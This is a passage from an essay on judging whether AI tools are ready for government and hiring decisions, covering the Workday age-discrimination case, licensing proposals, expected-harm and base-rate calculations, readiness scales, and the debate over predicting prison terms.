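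In filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features, which customers choose whether to switch on, scored most of them. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

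This is a serious point about causation, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected with or without AI. It does not show that the tools are neutral, which would require comparing rejection rates. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, but the data it handed over contains no ages, so nobody could have calculated an impact ratio from it. A rule requiring vendors to keep suitable test data would help both sides, since an innocent vendor could clear itself much sooner.

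### Proposals for justification before use

Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has examined whether the tools are biased. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that such an examination should happen before anyone uses a high-risk system. The developer would have to show a licensing agency that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. If the evidence were inconclusive, the agency would refuse the licence, whereas in a lawsuit inconclusive evidence usually means that the injured person loses.

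Malgieri and Pasquale argue that many harms from AI are foreseeable and that the people harmed often have little recourse. They want the justification for a system to cover its purpose and choice of data as well as its technical performance. They regard the AI Act as a first step and would widen its scope, strengthen its requirements and make the justification public.

One objection is that a developer cannot justify a use it does not control. A licence would have to specify the use, and the office would have to supply its own evidence. This arrangement would be closer to Green's proposal that agencies justify their tools.

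Frequent updates cause another difficulty because evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. For medical software, the FDA partly addresses this by approving a plan for future changes, including the tests each new version must pass. This works for predictable changes but less well when a vendor replaces the whole model.

Licensing also needs a competent agency. The EU postponed rules that mostly rely on self-assessment because standards and authorities were not ready. If a licence had been compulsory, the same delays would have kept every new high-risk system, good or bad, off the market. Large companies could wait and pay for the tests, while smaller competitors might give up.

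The main drawback is that people would face the existing process in the meantime. Human recruiters need no licence, although the average large US employer in the experiment by Kline and colleagues discriminated more by race than recent models do in simple name tests. An agency that demanded proof of zero bias would keep out tools that could reduce discrimination. Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal would be easier to defend if it required the developer to show that the system does at least as well as the process it replaces for each affected group.

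Under that standard, the case for licensing is strongest for government decisions about benefits, liberty and asylum. Claimants cannot go to a competitor, they seldom have lawyers, and undetected errors may never reach a court. The case is weaker for hiring, where there are too many uses for an agency to examine individually. An enforced audit requirement, with results published for each type of job, would probably achieve more there at a lower cost.

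## How to judge whether a system is ready for a given decision

Requiring a new system to do at least as well as the process it replaces helps only if someone can compare the two. The comparison involves both arithmetic and a judgement about which harms matter most. An office should write down how it will do the calculations and weigh the harms before it sees any results, while nobody knows which choices would favour the tool.

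### Fix the use and the comparator

Readiness has to be judged for a particular system in a particular use, so the office first has to describe the use precisely enough to test it. For example, "summaries of medical letters and interview transcripts, for officials who decide disability claims with the full file open" is specific enough if the office also lists the languages, the model version and the settings, whereas "AI for benefits claims" is too vague.

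Settings can matter as much as the model. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial-recognition product at its default confidence threshold. The product falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, but its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it did not know it had to change the default.

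Offices tend to measure the tool's errors but guess at their officials' errors, which should be measured with the same care. In a fair test, the tool and the officials work on the same past files, and reviewers mark the results without knowing which are which. The test should also include cheaper improvements, such as a clearer form or a checklist. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which simple formulas that can be worked out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks.

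### Compare expected harm

The office then multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its cost, and adds the cost of delay:

expected harm per claim = (share wrongly refused × cost of a wrong refusal) + (share wrongly approved × cost of a wrong approval) + (weeks of waiting × cost of a week)

Suppose a wrong refusal does 100 units of harm, a wrong approval 20 and a week of waiting 0.5. All figures in this example are invented.

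| | Officials alone | Officials with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 6% of claims | 7% of claims |
| Wrongly approved | 4% of claims | 3% of claims |
| Average wait | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Expected harm per claim | 6 + 0.8 + 5 = 11.8 | 7 + 0.6 + 3 = 10.6 |

Both options get 90% of claims right, so an accuracy score would not show which is better. The tool does better only because it is faster. If a week of waiting counts as 0.2 units, the two options tie at 8.8, and if it counts as less, officials do better alone. The choice depends on whether a week without a decision is more than 1/500 as bad as a wrong refusal. Testing the model cannot show this, and claimants like Rosa Lima know more about it than the vendor or the manager whose targets depend on speed.

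The office should repeat the calculation with every set of weights for the errors that a reasonable person might choose. If the tool comes out better each time, the exact weights do not matter. If the answer changes, someone accountable to the public should make the choice and explain it. The office must also measure error rates in the final decisions, after officials have reviewed the outputs, because those decisions are what affect claimants.

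### When the problem is rare

Expected harm can be surprisingly high when a tool searches for something uncommon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the office considers a second tool, which flags possible fraud, and that 5% of the office's 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The tool flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of honest claims unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
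|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest claims | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| All claims | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 450 guilty claimants and 475 innocent ones, so a flagged claimant is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. The vendor could still truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%, but a tool that never flagged anyone would also be 95% accurate.

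The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × fraud rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × fraud rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate)]

With a fraud rate of 5%, this gives 49%. If the same tool is used in an office where only 0.5% of claims are fraudulent, the result falls to 8%. Wang and colleagues describe a real case of this problem, the Public Safety Assessment, a US tool that informs decisions on whether to hold defendants before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool, which has led courts to detain too many people.

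The harm from false flags depends on what officials do with them. With the same costs as before, stopping payment to everyone flagged costs 475 × 100 for the honest claimants and 50 × 20 for the missed fraud, or 48,500 units. Paying every claim would cost only 10,000. Suppose instead that an official checks the documents after each flag, which costs the office 3 units and an honest claimant 2. If the check always finds the truth, the total falls to 4,725. If officials already investigate 1,000 claims on suspicion and find 300 frauds among them, that process costs 8,400. The tool would then cost less than the existing process, but only with the document check.

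The Home Office once acted on automated flags without checking them. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for student visas, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Flagging 97% of tests should have raised doubts about the method, but Raji and colleagues report that the Home Office began cancelling visas without an expert opinion on the evidence. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those estimates apply to the tests marked invalid, about 340 to 10,000 of them were wrongly marked.

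### How much evidence a rare harm needs

Some errors are so serious that an office wants to know how often they occur before it has seen one. If reviewers check 300 summaries and find no invented criminal convictions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

This follows from a short calculation. If a failure occurs at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean record satisfies

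(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians treat this as a 95% upper bound on the true rate. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 cases, the office therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. If it finds one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases in total.

Each group of concern also needs its own 3,000 files, because 3,000 clean files in English are poor evidence about files translated from Portuguese. For four languages, the total is 12,000.

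The cases have to be independent. An office that runs 60 files 50 times each has 3,000 outputs, but if the repeats of each file nearly always agree, those outputs provide little more evidence than 60 cases, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. The reviewers also have to notice failures. If they catch only half, the office needs 6,000 clean cases instead of 3,000.

Few offices can check 3,000 files, and not all of them should have to. The target should be based on the error rate of officials working without the tool. If they misread a decisive fact in one file out of 200, finding no such error by the tool in about 600 files is enough to show that it does better. Requiring 3,000 would delay a tool that may already be more accurate than the officials it helps.

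### What an average leaves out

Two systems with the same expected harm can still differ in ways that matter. The first is whether they estimate the right thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) recommends settling this before anyone builds the tool. It uses the social science idea of validity, which means that a measure captures what it is supposed to. Wang and colleagues discuss a contrast from economists who favour such tools. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain, but decisions about people usually do affect the outcome. For example, a court may set a higher bail because it predicts reoffending, and the higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

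An appeal that only runs the claim through the system again may correct a random mistake, but it will repeat a consistent one. Only an official who opens the file can correct a consistent mistake.

Some errors are also much easier to undo than others. An office can repay a late benefit with interest, but it may not be able to bring back an asylum seeker it has wrongly deported. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, according to Raji and colleagues. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An office should also be able to reverse its decision to adopt a tool. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) advises policymakers to keep the capacity to work without the model.

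An average also doesn't show who bears the errors. Wang and colleagues would hold a system to a higher standard when the decision imposes a burden such as detention, when the consequences are severe, and when people cannot go elsewhere. They also cite a mathematical limit on equal treatment. Suppose two districts each send in 1,000 claims, of which 10% are fraudulent in the first and 5% in the second. A tool catches 90% of the fraud in both, and half of its flags are right in both. It then flags 90 of the 900 honest claimants in the first district (10%) but only 45 of the 950 in the second (4.7%). As long as the tool makes mistakes and the fraud rates differ, the districts cannot have the same share of fraud caught, the same share of correct flags, and the same share of honest claimants flagged. The office has to decide which kind of equality matters most for this decision and tell people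 what it chose.

### Readiness scales

Engineers often summarize such evidence in a single number. NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked successfully in operation. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts the scale to machine learning, with levels from 0 to 9. A project must pass a review to move up a level. Developers need real data from the intended use by Level 4, run tests such as silent running at Level 8, and monitor the released system at Level 9.

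Two of the scale's rules are useful even to an office that doesn't use the scale. First, a system is only as ready as its least ready part, so a product that combines an excellent LLM with untested Portuguese transcription counts as untested. Second, if developers change any component after release, the system returns to Level 7 or lower. At Level 7, engineers test how the parts work together.

Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, merged this scale with two others. Their levels depend mainly on whether the evidence comes from a laboratory, a realistic setting or actual operation. A known gap, such as doubt about whether the developer may legally use the data, limits the level however good the results are. The evidence also has to match the claim. If a developer tests a tool on English letters but describes it as suitable for all letters, the tool gets the level the tests support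 for all letters, which is usually lower. A system released without monitoring cannot reach Level 9, so the Home Office's asylum summaries would have started at Level 8 at best.

Vasquez and colleagues built software that rates projects from short descriptions. If a description omits a topic such as data quality, the project's level stays the same. That makes sense for their software, but an office buying a system should treat the omission as a gap, because the vendor decides what to mention.

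The numbers are also less exact than they look. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier LLM assistant that matched the experts' level for only four of eight prototypes and was one level off for three more. Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) proposed a framework that adds criteria such as governance and user readiness, and found that technically mature systems often fell short on them. But they scored hypothetical systems, so their findings illustrate the method and are not evidence about real products.

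The main weakness of all these scales is that they don't compare a tool with any other way of making the decision. The invented fraud tool could reach Level 9 while flagging more honest people than guilty ones. A scale is a good checklist for finding work a developer has skipped, but a high level does not show that a tool improves decisions.

### Arguments for caution

Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI often skip the question of whether a product works at all. If it does not, they say, it has no benefits to weigh and should not be on the market. They examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and found impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appeared only after release, and false claims by sellers. One impossible task is judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. Idaho's formula for limiting assistance to disabled people was an engineering mistake.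 Its developers had to discard two thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data, but they built the formula anyway.

These cases come from a database of incidents, so we can't tell from them what share of products fail, and they predate most office use of LLMs. But the advice to check first that a product works is still sound. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

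Wang and colleagues object to "predictive optimization", their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They identify seven flaws. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, the data may measure the wrong thing or come from a different population, and social outcomes are hard to predict. The tools also perform unequally across groups, give people little chance to contest a decision, and reward people who game them. The researchers found full or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight tools they studied closely. In 2023 they concluded that such tools are illegitimate unless the developer can justify them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

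Lima's summary falls outside this category because it describes a file and does not forecast anything, but an LLM that rates applicants by how well they will do the job falls within it. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developers of such tools, since they have the data. But Wang and colleagues judge tools mainly against their developers' promises. A tool can fall well short of those promises and still do better than the official it assists, who also has to guess at the future and whose guesses perhaps nobody has checked. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased.

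Two members of that team, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, later argued in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI slowly, and with good reason, in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They need time to learn how a system fails, and regulators limit how fast they can go. This is truer of hospital equipment than of chatbots, which people can start using without procurement or a trial, as many did with ChatGPT Health. An office therefore has to arrange for slow adoption rather than assume it will happen.

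*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, July 2026) argues that LLMs are not yet safe to triage patients with little or no involvement from a clinician, though it does not object to tools that assist clinicians. A triage nurse who hears only "I have a headache" asks whether it came on suddenly, because a sudden severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain. Models often fail to ask. In one study the paper cites, researchers reduced the information in the patient's history from 100% to 20% in 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The share of cases in which models recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

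Sivanathan and colleagues also argue that most evaluations leave out the patients who would expose this problem. In one study, an autonomous system's first-choice diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 primary-care consultations. That figure covers only cases in which the system was confident enough, and agreement on the rest was 87.0%. Leaving out uncertain cases is fair if the system passes them to a doctor in practice. The study also excluded patients with several unrelated problems or no clear diagnosis, which is harder to defend because such patients will still seek care. A review of 4,609 studies found only 19 randomised trials that followed real patients.

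Sivanathan and colleagues make a convincing case that the evidence is missing, but they argue less convincingly that people would be worse off. For a comparison with what patients do otherwise, they cite a trial by Bean and colleagues, in which people who consulted a chatbot did no better than the control group, and did worse on one measure. That is a good reason not to assume a benefit, but the trial used general-purpose models from 2024 and did not test a system designed for triage. Sivanathan and colleagues recognise that sending everyone to hospital would also be a failure.

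### What waiting costs

The best argument against caution is that the existing process harms people every day and nobody has to justify it. Officials miss facts, and judges treat similar defendants differently. Large US employers, on average, favoured white-sounding names by more than recent models do in simple tests. If a tool would reduce these errors, people receive wrong decisions that the office could have prevented during each month of further study.

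In some tests, models do better than professionals. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a blinded comparison on real emergency cases in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed attending physicians at every stage measured. The model worked from clinicians' notes, and it was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that doctors must not miss. In a randomised study of 13,917 people, AI agents that conducted a structured interview about symptoms produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who read the same dialogue. That result weakens the claim that LLMs cannot gather information, because the agents did well once their designers made them ask questions systematically.

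*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges who had taken part in an earlier experiment. Each judge decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The researchers varied whether the precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the court. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight than it deserved. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, and tests with many other models largely gave the same result.

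GPT-4o applied the law better than the judges did. Posner and Saran leave open whether that makes it a better judge, because law students in the same experiment also followed the rules more strictly than the judges, and few people would want students to replace them. Experienced judges may bend a rule to avoid an unjust result, but sympathy for a defendant's personality is a poor reason to do so, since an unpleasant defendant has the same right to a correct ruling. The experiment was limited to a single case with prepared facts, and its 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight for each. In a further experiment on which state's or country's law applies to a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

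Offices may still have good reason to run trials, because a trial delays release but can also show whether a tool does harm. Suppose an office that decides 100,000 claims a year thinks a tool is 80% likely to prevent 1,000 wrong refusals a year and 20% likely to cause 3,000 more. Releasing it everywhere immediately would prevent an expected 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 wrong refusals in the first year. If a three-month trial reliably identified a bad tool, the office could release only a good one and prevent an expected 0.8 × 1,000 × 0.75 = 600, even if the trial itself helped nobody. If the trial took longer than nine months, immediate release would prevent more wrong refusals in the first year, but the office would risk keeping a harmful tool.

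If the office were instead 95% sure that the tool helps, immediate release would prevent an expected 800 wrong refusals, compared with about 710 for the three-month trial. Caution is therefore most useful when people are unsure, the possible harm is large and the test is quick. An office that already has good evidence needs a reason to keep waiting. A regulator that wants evidence can reduce the harm from waiting by making trials easier to run.

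### Predicting prison terms

When we judge a system by adding up its expected harms, we assume it would be acceptable if it were accurate enough. A dispute among language researchers raises the question of whether some uses should be refused however accurate the system is.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, trained a model on more than 200,000 Chinese criminal cases to predict the prison term for each charge from the prosecutors' accusation. The model gave the exact number of months for 8.9% of charges and came within 20% of the actual term for 42.6%. The researchers warned that judges might depend on it too much and recommended using it only as an anonymous extra check when other judges review a sentence.

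In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used a paper on predictions about defendants to ask what the field should publish. They objected that its dataset contained surnames and other details that could identify defendants, that nobody had told the defendants, and that the paper mentioned no ethical review. They also asked how much weight a judge should give such a prediction, and suggested that algorithms arguably should not be used at all for decisions about human freedom.

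Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended the research. They wrote that the judgments were already public and that academic freedom requires critics to show a real risk before blocking a study. They considered the danger of a court using the model to be small, "not to say almost completely theoretical". Because they did not argue that courts should use it, someone can agree with them about publication and still agree with Leins and colleagues about sentencing.

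Their reassurance is now outdated as a general view of legal AI. Posner and Saran write that judges and arbitrators already use off-the-shelf LLMs, though this is not evidence that any court uses the 2019 model to predict sentences.

A useful test is whether a perfect score would answer the objection to using a system. It largely would for Lima's summary, because a summary that was always faithful and complete would leave little to complain about. But a model should not set prison sentences, however well it predicts them. It predicts the sentences that past judges gave, so a perfect version would reproduce their prejudices along with their wisdom. A defendant is also entitled to have a person consider circumstances that no earlier case contained and answer for the result.

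The argument is weaker against a check that can only prompt a review of the sentence. Such a check could help a defendant whose sentence is far harsher than usual for the same crime, and judges are inconsistent enough for this to matter. The 2019 model was much too inaccurate for this use. If it had flagged every sentence that differed from its prediction by more than 20%, it would have flagged 57% of all sentences. A better model could be worth testing as a safeguard against unusually long sentences, provided that its flags could never lead to a longer one.

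### When models keep improving

Developers have since replaced GPT-4o, o1 and most of the other models in these studies, and some of the results will go out of date sooner than others. A better model may correctly read a letter that its predecessor misread, but it does not correct a badly chosen target and cannot make an official open the file. Sivanathan and colleagues doubt that models will learn to ask for missing information just by getting larger, but this is a prediction about training methods that new tests could overturn.

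An office should therefore build a test that it can reuse on each new model. Lavin and colleagues recommend a "golden dataset", a fixed set of cases on which developers measure each new version. A benefits office that has 3,000 files with verified answers can repeat its test on a new model within days. It should not share the files with vendors, because a model trained on the answers will score well without being any better. Effects on people take longer to measure, so the office needs a new trial only when an update changes what officials see or how they work.

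Expecting a better model next year is rarely a good reason to reject one that already beats the comparator. The office can use today's model and switch later, unless a long contract or the loss of staff skills would make switching hard. Expected progress also doesn't justify releasing a tool that fails its tests today, because claimants would bear the errors until the tool improved. When the office rejects a tool, it should set a date for the next test, since a tool that was unready with a 2024 model may be ready with a 2026 one.
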